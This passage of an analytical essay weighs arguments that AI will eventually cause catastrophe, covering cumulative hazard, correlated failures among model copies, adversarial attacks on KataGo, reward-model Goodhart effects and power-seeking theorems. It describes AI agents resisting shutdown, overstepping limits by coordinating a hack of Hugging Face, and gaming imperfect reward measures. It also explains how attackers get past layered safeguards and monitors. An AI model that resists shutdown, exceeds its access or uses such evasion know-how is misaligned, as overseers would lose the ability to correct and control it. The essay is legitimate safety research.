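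The post also considers agents whose hazard declines as they work. For example, if the chance of success after t hours were 0.5 raised to the power √t, the agent would still complete half of its one-hour tasks, but it would complete 25% of its four-hour tasks instead of the 6% expected under a constant hazard. When hazard declines, a new agent starts at the high initial failure rate, so the post concludes that splitting a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry. Similarly, if AI developers replace a system every few months, its successor may not inherit the low hazard that the old one had reached.

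### Not knowing the hazard

The calculations so far assume a known hazard, but nobody knows the yearly hazard from advanced AI. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to be zero or 1% a year, forever. The probability of catastrophe within a century is then half of the 63% that a 1% yearly hazard would give, or about 32%. Over any longer period it still never passes 50%, because there is an even chance that the hazard is zero.

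Averaging the two hazards before applying the formula overstates the cumulative risk. The average is 0.5% a year, which gives 39% for the century and near certainty in the long run. That average is right for the first year but too high afterwards, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the lower hazard. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with even odds and then saw a safe century would assign a 27% probability to the 1% hazard. Their estimate for the following year would be about 0.27%, down from 0.5%, even though the system had not changed.

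Yampolskiy could object that the example allows a hazard of exactly zero, while he holds that no advanced system is perfectly safe. Replacing the zero with one in a million removes the 50% ceiling, but the probability of catastrophe is still about 32% after a century and just over 50% after 10,000 years, and it takes a million years to reach 82%. Over any period that people normally plan for, a hazard that small gives almost the same probability of catastrophe as a hazard of zero.

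A better objection is that a safe century with weak systems is little evidence that stronger ones are safe. The calculation assumes that the hazard stays constant. If each new system is more dangerous than the last, a clean record may lead us to underestimate the risk.

### Many copies of one model

The billion-action example assumes that the actions are independent, which is doubtful when the same model carries out all of them. Copies of a model have the same failure set, meaning the inputs or situations in which the system violates its specification. If one copy fails on an input, another copy given the same input will probably fail too.

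Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one copy fails is 63%. If the copies either all fail together or all work, that chance is only 0.1%. On average, one copy fails in both cases. So if a single failure would be enough for a catastrophe, treating copies that fail together as independent overstates the risk.

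The opposite is true if people can cope with a few failures but not with many at once. The chance that ten or more copies fail in the same year is about one in ten million if they fail independently, but one in a thousand if they fail together, which is about 10,000 times higher.

Similar reasoning applies when copies check each other's work. If two checkers each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, both miss only one dangerous action in 10,000. If they are copies that miss the same actions, the second checker catches nothing new, and one in 100 still gets through.

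Real copies fall between these extremes because they do different work and receive different inputs. Whether their similarity raises or lowers the total risk depends on how many failures it would take to cause a catastrophe.

### Yudkowsky's condition for self-modification

An AI that rewrites itself faces a new risk with every rewrite, so small risks could add up quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, considered what it would take to prove that such a system can't have stable goals. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes in his 2020 paper, Yudkowsky says the proof could show that no AI can modify itself with knowably stable goals and "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification".

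"Cumulative" means the bound applies to all the rounds together. If the bound is 1%, a designer only has to keep the total probability of failure below 1%. This is a weaker demand than perfect safety, so it is harder to prove that nobody can meet it. Yampolskiy's proof rules out only 100% certainty, so it leaves open a cumulative failure probability of 1%.

The demand is still severe. If a system rewrites itself a billion times, and the rounds are independent and equally risky, each round's chance of failure can be at most about one in 100 billion.

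Designers can also meet the bound by using the same method to check every change. Suppose they are 99% confident that the method is sound, meaning that it never lets a bad change through. The total probability of failure is then at most 1%, whether the system rewrites itself ten times or a billion times, because every round depends on the same assumption and the risk of its being false counts only once. Finding a method that deserves such confidence is difficult.

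### The cost of keeping the total low

In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies how much improvement a system must give up to keep its cumulative risk low. The system keeps proposing changes to itself, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. In each round, the gate has some probability of accepting a change if it is unsafe, and Scrivens requires these probabilities to have a finite sum over all rounds. He also requires the expected number of good changes accepted to grow without limit, since a gate that rejects everything would be safe but useless.

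Scrivens describes a system that meets the first requirement as "almost surely safe", but this is too strong. Suppose every proposed change is unsafe, and the gate has a 50% chance of accepting the change in each of the first ten rounds and no chance afterwards. The probabilities add up to 5, which is finite, yet the system has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of never accepting an unsafe change. A finite sum keeps that chance above zero, but the sum has to be small for the chance to be high.

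The main theorem concerns gates that classify changes by their measurable features, without proving anything about the changes. Such a gate can't meet both requirements if safe and unsafe changes look enough alike and the error rate falls at least as fast as a power of the round number n, such as 1/n². As the gate becomes stricter, it also rejects more of the safe changes.

Scrivens gives an example with a million rounds in which the chances of accepting an unsafe change add up to 1. The best classifier would accept about 87 out of a million good changes, while a gate that requires proof would accept about 500,000. The size of this gap depends on how easy it is to tell safe changes from unsafe ones. His formula gives 87 when the two groups differ on average by one standard deviation, but almost 600,000 when they differ by five. Scrivens reports differences below 0.1 in three test systems,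 which would make the changes even harder to classify.

A total of 1 is also not very strict. If every proposed change were unsafe and the risk were spread evenly over the million rounds, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. If most proposals were safe, that chance would be smaller.

Scrivens also tested a proof-based gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate accepted about 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that his estimates of how strongly the model's behaviour responds to changes in its parameters were correct. This is far from a proof about superintelligence, but it is an example of a gate whose risk need not accumulate with each round, so the theorem about classifiers does not cover every safety method.

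### Why hazards might rise

Yampolskiy expects the hazard to rise. He argued in his 2020 paper that control over a system declines as its capability and autonomy increase. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he accepted that defenders can "keep up for a while" but said they can't do so indefinitely, because the gap in intelligence becomes too large.

If he is right, even a very low hazard today would be little comfort. A hazard that starts at one in 10,000 a year and doubles every year gives a probability of catastrophe of about 10% after ten years and 93% after fourteen. This result depends entirely on the forecast that the hazard will keep doubling, and it requires no theorem about the limits of proof.

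Yampolskiy also argues that a general AI has infinitely many possible failures, so infinitely many will remain however many patches people apply. This doesn't show that the hazard stays high. For example, a system could have infinitely many flaws, the first with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125%, and so on, for a total of about 1%. If engineers fix the most dangerous remaining flaw at the end of each year, the total hazard halves every year. The risk over all time is then only about 2%, even though infinitely many flaws always remain.

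The example assumes that engineers can find the worst flaw before it causes a catastrophe and can fix it without creating another. Yampolskiy disputes the second assumption because he thinks every patch introduces new vulnerabilities. The hazard stays the same if each patch adds as much risk as it removes, and rises if it adds more. Settling the dispute would require comparing the danger of the flaws engineers remove with the danger of those they introduce, not just counting the flaws that remain.

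Self-modification could make the balance worse. A system that changes itself to perform better may choose a more flexible model because it improves performance now, but a model that is too flexible can fit its training data without learning a rule that works on new cases. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) proves that if there is no limit on how flexible the system's model can become, changes that seem beneficial can make a learnable task unlearnable. With a fixed limit, the usual learning guarantees still hold. This is a reason to worry about unlimited self-modification, but an unreliable learner isn't necessarily catastrophic, and designers can impose a limit.

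Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because a more capable successor might have different goals and threaten the original. An AI would face much the same problem with its successor that people face with AI. If Salib is right, one of the main reasons to expect rising hazards is weaker than it looks. But he acknowledges that people might build dangerous superintelligence without help from AI, so his argument doesn't imply that hazards will fall.

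### Whether risk will fall

Ord uses "existential security" to mean a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Existential risks include every threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential, not only AI. On this view, humanity may be passing through a dangerous period that will end if people learn to manage the technologies that threaten them. A high hazard today would then be a poor guide to the hazard in 500 years.

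In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) criticises the assumption that risk will fall in this way. He extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to examine the claim that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable because it protects a very long future.

If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average. Preventing a catastrophe in this century would then save much less than people often suppose, because another would probably follow soon. If the risk stayed at 0.1% per century, the average would be 999 centuries. So someone who thinks that the risk is high now and that preventing catastrophe protects an enormously long future must also assume that the risk will fall sharply. Thorstad doubts there is enough evidence that it will.

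One proposed reason to expect risk to fall is that a richer society can spend more on safety. A comment under the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* discusses a model of this kind by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The commenter had the impression, but had not checked it in detail, that the result comes from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and at a fast enough rate. If so, the model is useful for working out what would follow from a rapid fall in risk, but it gives little independent reason to expect one.

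Thorstad's criticism does not show that risk will stay high, because it identifies only a lack of evidence that risk will fall. A risk that never falls will add up, as Yampolskiy's argument requires, but the risk could already be low and remain so. A constant hazard of one in a million per year gives only a 0.01% chance of catastrophe in a century, even if safety never improves.

The likelihood of catastrophe also depends on the time horizon, because even a small risk adds up if it persists. Thorstad returned to the subject in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, and according to a summary of that paper, the first mistake concerns cumulative risk. For an even chance of surviving a billion years, a constant hazard would have to be below about 7 in 100 million per century. If Yampolskiy's "eventually" covers a billion years, a tiny hazard that never goes away is enough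 to support his claim. But Fridman had asked him about a hundred years, and near certainty of catastrophe within that time would require a much larger hazard.

For the probability of catastrophe within a century to reach 99%, a constant hazard would have to be about 4.5% a year. A changing hazard could give the same result if it started lower and rose enough, or started higher and did not fall too far. The added premise is therefore that the hazards are large enough, and decline slowly enough if they decline at all, to add up to a large total over the period in question.

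## Search that finds rare failures: adversaries and optimization

A hazard rate based on ordinary use assumes that nobody picks the situations in which a system is used. Suppose a system fails in one ordinary use out of a billion. Over a million such uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1%. If someone instead searches for a failure with a method that works half the time, the chance is 50%, or 500 times higher, even though the system hasn't changed.

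Making failures rarer may not help against a searcher. If engineers shrink the failure set to one in a trillion inputs, the chance of hitting it in a million ordinary uses falls to one in a million. But if the searcher's clues still lead to the remaining failures, the searcher still has a 50% chance of finding one.

Whether a search can find a rare failure depends on the clues it gets along the way. Imagine two safes, each with a hundred dials of ten digits, so that only one of 10¹⁰⁰ combinations opens each safe. The first safe gives no sign until every dial is right. The second clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit. A burglar who listens for the clicks can open the second safe in at most 1,000 tries, ten for each dial, but has practically no chance of opening the first. Someone who turns the dials at random has practically no chance with either. If the combination that opens a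 safe represents a failure, the two failures are equally rare, but the clicks make the second one easy to find.

The argument for catastrophe adds two premises about search. One is adversarial selection, in which someone who wants a failure chooses the inputs. The other is optimization pressure, the strength of a search for options that score well on a given measure. Optimization can lead to a failure even if nobody wants one, because an option can score well for reasons the designers never intended.

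### How much a good clue is worth

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference between random testing and guided search. One of the systems tested was an AI agent that controls a simulated human body and has to keep it standing. Across five such agents, random testing needed a median of about 110,000 episodes to find a fall.

Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, so the training records contained enough falls to train a second network to predict which starting positions were dangerous. The search then drew a batch of random starting positions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. It found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. On a driving simulator, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 1,000 to 5.

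The predictor works only if the finished agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Their searcher was also a tester trying to make the agent safer, and developers usually know more about those earlier failures than an outside attacker does.

### Errors close to ordinary inputs

A small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, even if a person can hardly see the difference. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. An attacker can search for them by trying small changes to an ordinary picture.

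*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) replaced pictures with a simpler task to study why errors lie so close. A neural network had to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3.

After training on 50 million points, the network classified 20 million random test points without error. The researchers then took random points and moved each one along its sphere in small steps, choosing the direction that made the network's answer worse. This search found errors, and those on the inner sphere were on average 0.18 away from the starting point. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

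Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, for this task, errors must be nearby whatever network one uses, unless it makes none. If p is the share of the inner sphere that the network gets right and n is the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a maximum average distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in a billion gives about 0.27. So making errors ten million times rarer pushes them less than three times further away.

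The reason is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws it. A patch of errors around a pole has to reach almost to the equator before it covers even 1% of the surface, and by then most points are close to the patch. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) has a similar result for sets of any shape, as long as they are not too small.

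Not every accurate system has errors that a search can find. A simpler network, better suited to the spheres, learned a perfect solution when Gilmer and colleagues gave it unlimited training data, so it had no errors to find. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a robust classifier for the same data. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search also found no errors, though some may have existed.

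Errors also may not have to lie as close to typical inputs in real data as they do on spheres. For a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that covered 1% of the images but was 6.59 away from a typical image. An ordinary network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, yet its errors were only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore allows networks whose errors are much farther away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

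### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a good place to test whether very capable systems still have weaknesses that a search using little compute could find. Computers play Go far better than people do, and each player is already trying to make the other lose.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It first played older, weaker versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved.

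The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It set up positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

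They repeated the search against the patched program and found a different weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. When KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version and 95.7% against the patched one. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 36 of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%.

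The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of ordinary use had given little warning of a failure that researchers could produce almost at will with a directed search.

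KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary then won none of its 50 games against an updated version. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. They attacked later versions of KataGo with more of this special training. They also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to withstand the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. Each defence faced an adversary trained specifically against it:

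| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo, 2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on known attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used some form of ring. Another adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when that version searched 512 positions per move.

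The defences did make attacks harder. A new adversary trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training could make KataGo impractical to exploit. The studies don't rule that out, but they show that a program can be far better than any human on average and still lose to a weak player trained against it.

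Later work supports both the worry that ordinary tests miss failures and the hope that training against adversaries can reduce them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studied programs that play a card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though each defence was tested this way only once. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that training language models against an automated attacker also improved their resistance to attacks they hadn't trained on.

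### Does the attacker need only one flaw?

The common saying in computer security that a defender has to cover everything, while an attacker needs to find only one flaw, is correct about worst-case claims. It is not enough to predict that attackers will win, because it leaves out most of the factors that decide the outcome.

First, a flaw is useful to an attacker only if they have the time and computing power to find it. The safe without clicks has a combination that opens it, but no burglar has time to try them all. The ring attack on KataGo took about 2,200 days of graphics-processor time, and recovering a 47% win rate after the first defence took about 1,150 more. A large organisation could easily pay for that much computing, but defenders can increase the amount an attack needs.

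Several layers of defence can greatly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose an attack must get past three independent safeguards, and each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past any one of them. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked will need about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which safeguard stopped the attack can solve them one at a time and will need only about 30. If all three safeguards share the same weakness, as copies of a model checking each other's work might, about 10 attempts are enough.

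Detection can reverse the saying, because an attacker who can be stopped by a single alarm has to avoid every one. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. The attacker then has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before being caught.

But this helps only if the defender can see the attempts. An attacker with a copy of the system can practise in private and use the finished attack once. The Go researchers had this advantage, since they trained against fixed copies that couldn't raise an alarm or learn between games. Attackers without a copy may practise on a similar system. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Those rates are low, but a person who understood the trick could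 use it against other programs much more successfully.

Finally, defenders can repair what attackers find. Tseng and colleagues found it cheap to defend against any fixed attack, and in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. The trouble was that each repair covered too little. The rule about passing stopped the first adversary completely, whereas training on one kind of ring left KataGo open to rings of other shapes. Tseng and colleagues suggest training on many more attacks, or updating the defended program while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. (Repair is no help, of course, if the first successful attack is a catastrophe.)

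Anyone who uses adversaries as a premise about AI risk therefore has to estimate what resources attackers have, what they learn from failed attempts, and how quickly defenders notice and respond. The Go results justify a high estimate of an attacker's chance of success when the attacker has a private copy of the system and the defender doesn't change it. They are much weaker evidence about a system that people monitor, change and keep behind other safeguards.

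### Choosing the best of many options

Search can also lead to a failure even when everyone involved wants a good result. Suppose a company has a language model write N answers to a question, scores each answer automatically, and uses the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-N selection, and a larger N means more optimization pressure.

No automatic score is perfect, so we can write

U = V + X

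where U is the score, V is the answer's true value and X is the error. The winning answer has a high U, which it may owe to a high V, a high X or both. When selection favours errors over true value, the measure becomes a worse guide the harder people push on it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Whether this happens depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. On measure A, each score has an independent error that follows the same bell curve. Measure B is exact, except that one answer in 10,000 gets a huge bonus unrelated to its true value. The bonuses differ so much in size that the answer with the largest bonus always scores highest.

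| Number of answers compared | Average true value of the winner, measure A | Average true value of the winner, measure B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

As the batch grows, the winner keeps getting better under measure A, but under measure B it improves only at first and then falls back to the level of a randomly picked answer. This happens because a large enough batch almost certainly contains an undeserved bonus. Anyone who tried both measures on up to 1,000 answers would choose B, so good results under weak optimization may not hold under strong optimization.

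*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results of this kind for a slightly different selection rule, which picks at random from all options that score above a steadily rising threshold. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of true value, and much more prone to extremes than true value is, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options approaches the average across all options.

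Optimizing an imperfect measure more strongly raises the average true value without bound if three conditions hold: the measure's error is independent of true value, the probability of extreme errors falls faster than any exponential curve, and true value has no upper limit. Errors that follow a bell curve meet the second condition.

Independence matters as much as thin tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the measure is exact for very good and very bad options and has bell-curve errors only for options within one standard deviation of the average. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors. The average true value of the selected options approaches one, not zero as they state, because even among mediocre options a higher true value makes an extreme score easier to reach. Their point still holds, because past a certain stage extra selection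 achieves nothing.

These results apply to how developers train language models. In a common method, a reward model learns from human ratings to score a language model's answers, and the language model then trains to get high scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, hoping to keep the answers within the range where the scores are accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this may not work if errors in the scores are heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before 999 times out of 1,000 and once give an answer that is mistakenly scored at a million. Its average score would rise by about 1,000, but its overall behaviour would hardly change and its answers would be no more useful.

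When Kwa and colleagues tested reward models on 16,000 answers from a language model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. Yet an earlier study by Leo Gao and colleagues had found that true quality declines when a language model is optimized too far against a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors aren't independent of true value. If so, real training already breaks one of the conditions under which more optimization is safe.

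In their title, "catastrophic" means losing everything that optimization had gained. In the table, the winner under measure B ends up no worse than a random answer. It would end up worse only if the answers with undeserved bonuses were worse than average. If their average true value were −5, the last row would show −5 instead of zero. This can happen, but it is a further claim about which options exploit the measure, and it doesn't follow from the theorem or the size of the search.

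### What the search is looking for

Agents that can act on computer networks have more ways to reach a high score than a model that only writes answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can find unintended gaps. METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

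The probability that a search causes a catastrophe is the probability that it finds a failure multiplied by the probability that that failure is catastrophic. A better search can raise the first probability to nearly 100% without changing the second. If one in 1,000 of the failures a search might find is catastrophic, a search that always finds a failure has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Frequent searching can still be dangerous, because a thousand such searches, if their results are independent, have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

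The second number depends largely on the goal of the search. A thief looks for failures that make money, and most of those would not cause a catastrophe. Someone who wanted to cause as much damage as possible would look for the worst failures, and a good search for those would increase both numbers. In the attacks on KataGo, the researchers rewarded their adversaries for winning, so the attacks always aimed at a loss, the worst result for a Go program. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe needs a reason to expect that searches will aim at catastrophic failures, or that there will be enough searches for one to find such a failure by accident.

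## From loss of control to catastrophe

In a 2020 paper, Yampolskiy granted that losing control to AI need not mean existential risk, but later in the paper he wrote that if superintelligence is not properly controlled, the consequences "will be disastrous for everyone". Moving from the first statement to the second requires a premise about what an uncontrolled system would do.

People can lose control of a program without losing control of their future. The Conficker worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, infected millions of machines from 2008 onwards. Nobody ever removed it from all of them, but it did not cause a catastrophe.

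Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses an argument by another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, that sets out the steps in between. Carlsmith has one premise that some misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals people would not want them to have, will seek power over humans. He has another that this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, and yet another that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. (He also gives each premise a probability.)

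### How bad failures are

When Lex Fridman raised this gap on his podcast, Yampolskiy replied that damage grows with capability. A simple model shows how much this reply leaves open.

Suppose AI systems fail a million times a year, and each failure harms at least one person. How often a failure harms a billion people depends on how quickly failures become rarer as they get worse:

| How severity is distributed | At least 10 people | At least 1,000 | At least 1 million | At least 1 billion |
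|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline: ten times the harm is 10 times rarer | 100,000 a year | 1,000 a year | 1 a year | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Fast decline: ten times the harm is 100 times rarer | 10,000 a year | 1 a year | 1 in a million years | 1 in a trillion years |
| Slow decline, with a ceiling of 10 million people | 100,000 a year | 1,000 a year | 1 a year | never |

The total number of failures is the same in every row, so we can't infer from it how often the worst ones happen. Records of how severe the failures were would help somewhat. But with a slow decline and no ceiling, a failure that harms more than ten million people happens about once in ten years, so five years of records would probably look the same with or without the ceiling.

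Yampolskiy's reply is about the ceiling on how severe failures can be. If greater capability removes that ceiling, and failures become rarer only slowly as severity increases, billion-person failures go from impossible to one in 1,000 years, which is a real increase in risk. If failures become rarer quickly, removing the ceiling makes almost no difference. Greater capability could also slow this decline, making a larger share of failures severe. That could matter far more than removing the ceiling, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

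The table also treats severity as a matter of luck, but if a system harmed people as part of a plan, the harm would be as large as the plan required. Fridman asked how a superintelligence might carry out mass murder, and Yampolskiy answered that people can't foresee its methods, just as squirrels couldn't foresee how people might kill them.

That is plausible as far as methods go. An amateur can't predict a chess champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win, because the amateur knows the champion's goal. We don't know an uncontrolled superintelligence's goal, and Yampolskiy seems to agree. When Hagens suggested on The Great Simplification that an AI would have to be sadistic to torture people, Yampolskiy said that it might be curious about pain, and that we don't know how to predict the future states of a greater mind. If we can't predict those states, we also can't predict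 that it will want us dead. Fridman guessed that most of the bad outcomes would leave people alive, for instance drugged into contentment.

So a prediction of catastrophe needs some claim about what the system will aim for.

### Goals that most agents would share

The best-known claim of this kind is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Whether an agent's goal is to cure a disease or calculate digits of pi, it will usually do better if it keeps running and has more resources. Even if we didn't know its final goal, we might therefore predict that it would resist shutdown and gather resources. If people could switch it off, or wanted the same resources, it would have a reason to act against them.

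Thorstad points out that this reasoning runs together three claims of very different strength. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals, and the second is that those agents will pursue it. The third, which is much stronger, is that they will pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

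Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that pursuing something useful takes time and other resources that an agent may have better uses for. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to develop advanced technology.

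Some people answer that gaining power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be minor is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This reply is only partly convincing, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail when it tries to gain power, whatever it wants, and the risk of failure is one of the main reasons not to try.

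An agent can also want power and still leave others alone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, since they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI that cared a little about people might spare them if doing so barely interfered with its other goals. An AI that didn't care about people at all would lack this reason to spare them, so the argument depends on which goals AI systems are likely to have.

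### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized instrumental convergence mathematically in 2021. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. An optimal policy maximizes total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, once for every step into the future.

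They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. E means the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore roughly the agent's ability to get what it wants, averaged over a range of things it might want.

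The theorems, as Thorstad restates them, compare states that offer more options with states that offer fewer. Suppose the futures available from state A include a copy of all the futures available from state B, with the states relabelled. Then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions. If the agent can't reach either set of futures by any other action, moving to A is also optimal at least as often as moving to B. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour A as favour B.

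For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three places where it can stay, and it cares only about where it ends up. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four endings in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by entering the room. If the room had 99 places, shutdown would be best in 1% of the possible assignments.

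This is a sound result about optimal policies, but Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that resisting shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that power as Turner and colleagues define it would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales.

He also shows that the theorem can be used to predict harmless behaviour. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 297 places to stay and the room still has three, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 99% of arrangements. By the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, we should now expect agents to enter Dreamland.

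Thorstad sympathises with the reply that a sensible agent would see all this sheep-counting as much the same and wouldn't value one place in Dreamland far above another. But this reply undermines the original argument too. If we can't use the number of states in Dreamland to judge how likely the agent is to go there, we can't use the number of states in the room to judge how likely it is to resist shutdown.

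Finally, an agent acts on its actual rewards. Rearrangements of those rewards matter only if training could easily have produced them instead, and the theorem does not cover training.

### Agents with random goals

Gallow asks whether a superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires would, when choosing among n options, pick a certain kind of option with a probability above 1/n. This is a weak test, because with ten options, an option that the agent picks 11% of the time would pass.

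Gallow finds only three biases. An agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its current desires, and that give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the second bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to existential catastrophe.

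Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices that lead to one of a finite number of outcomes, and a utility function gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1. He calls the function randomly generated if swapping the values of different outcomes makes it no more or less likely, if no range of functions has zero probability, and if the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. He defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to the outcomes.

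Suppose option A lets the agent do everything that option B does, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely to choose A. If A extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses A with probability 1. These results are very general, but real options are rarely related in this way, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

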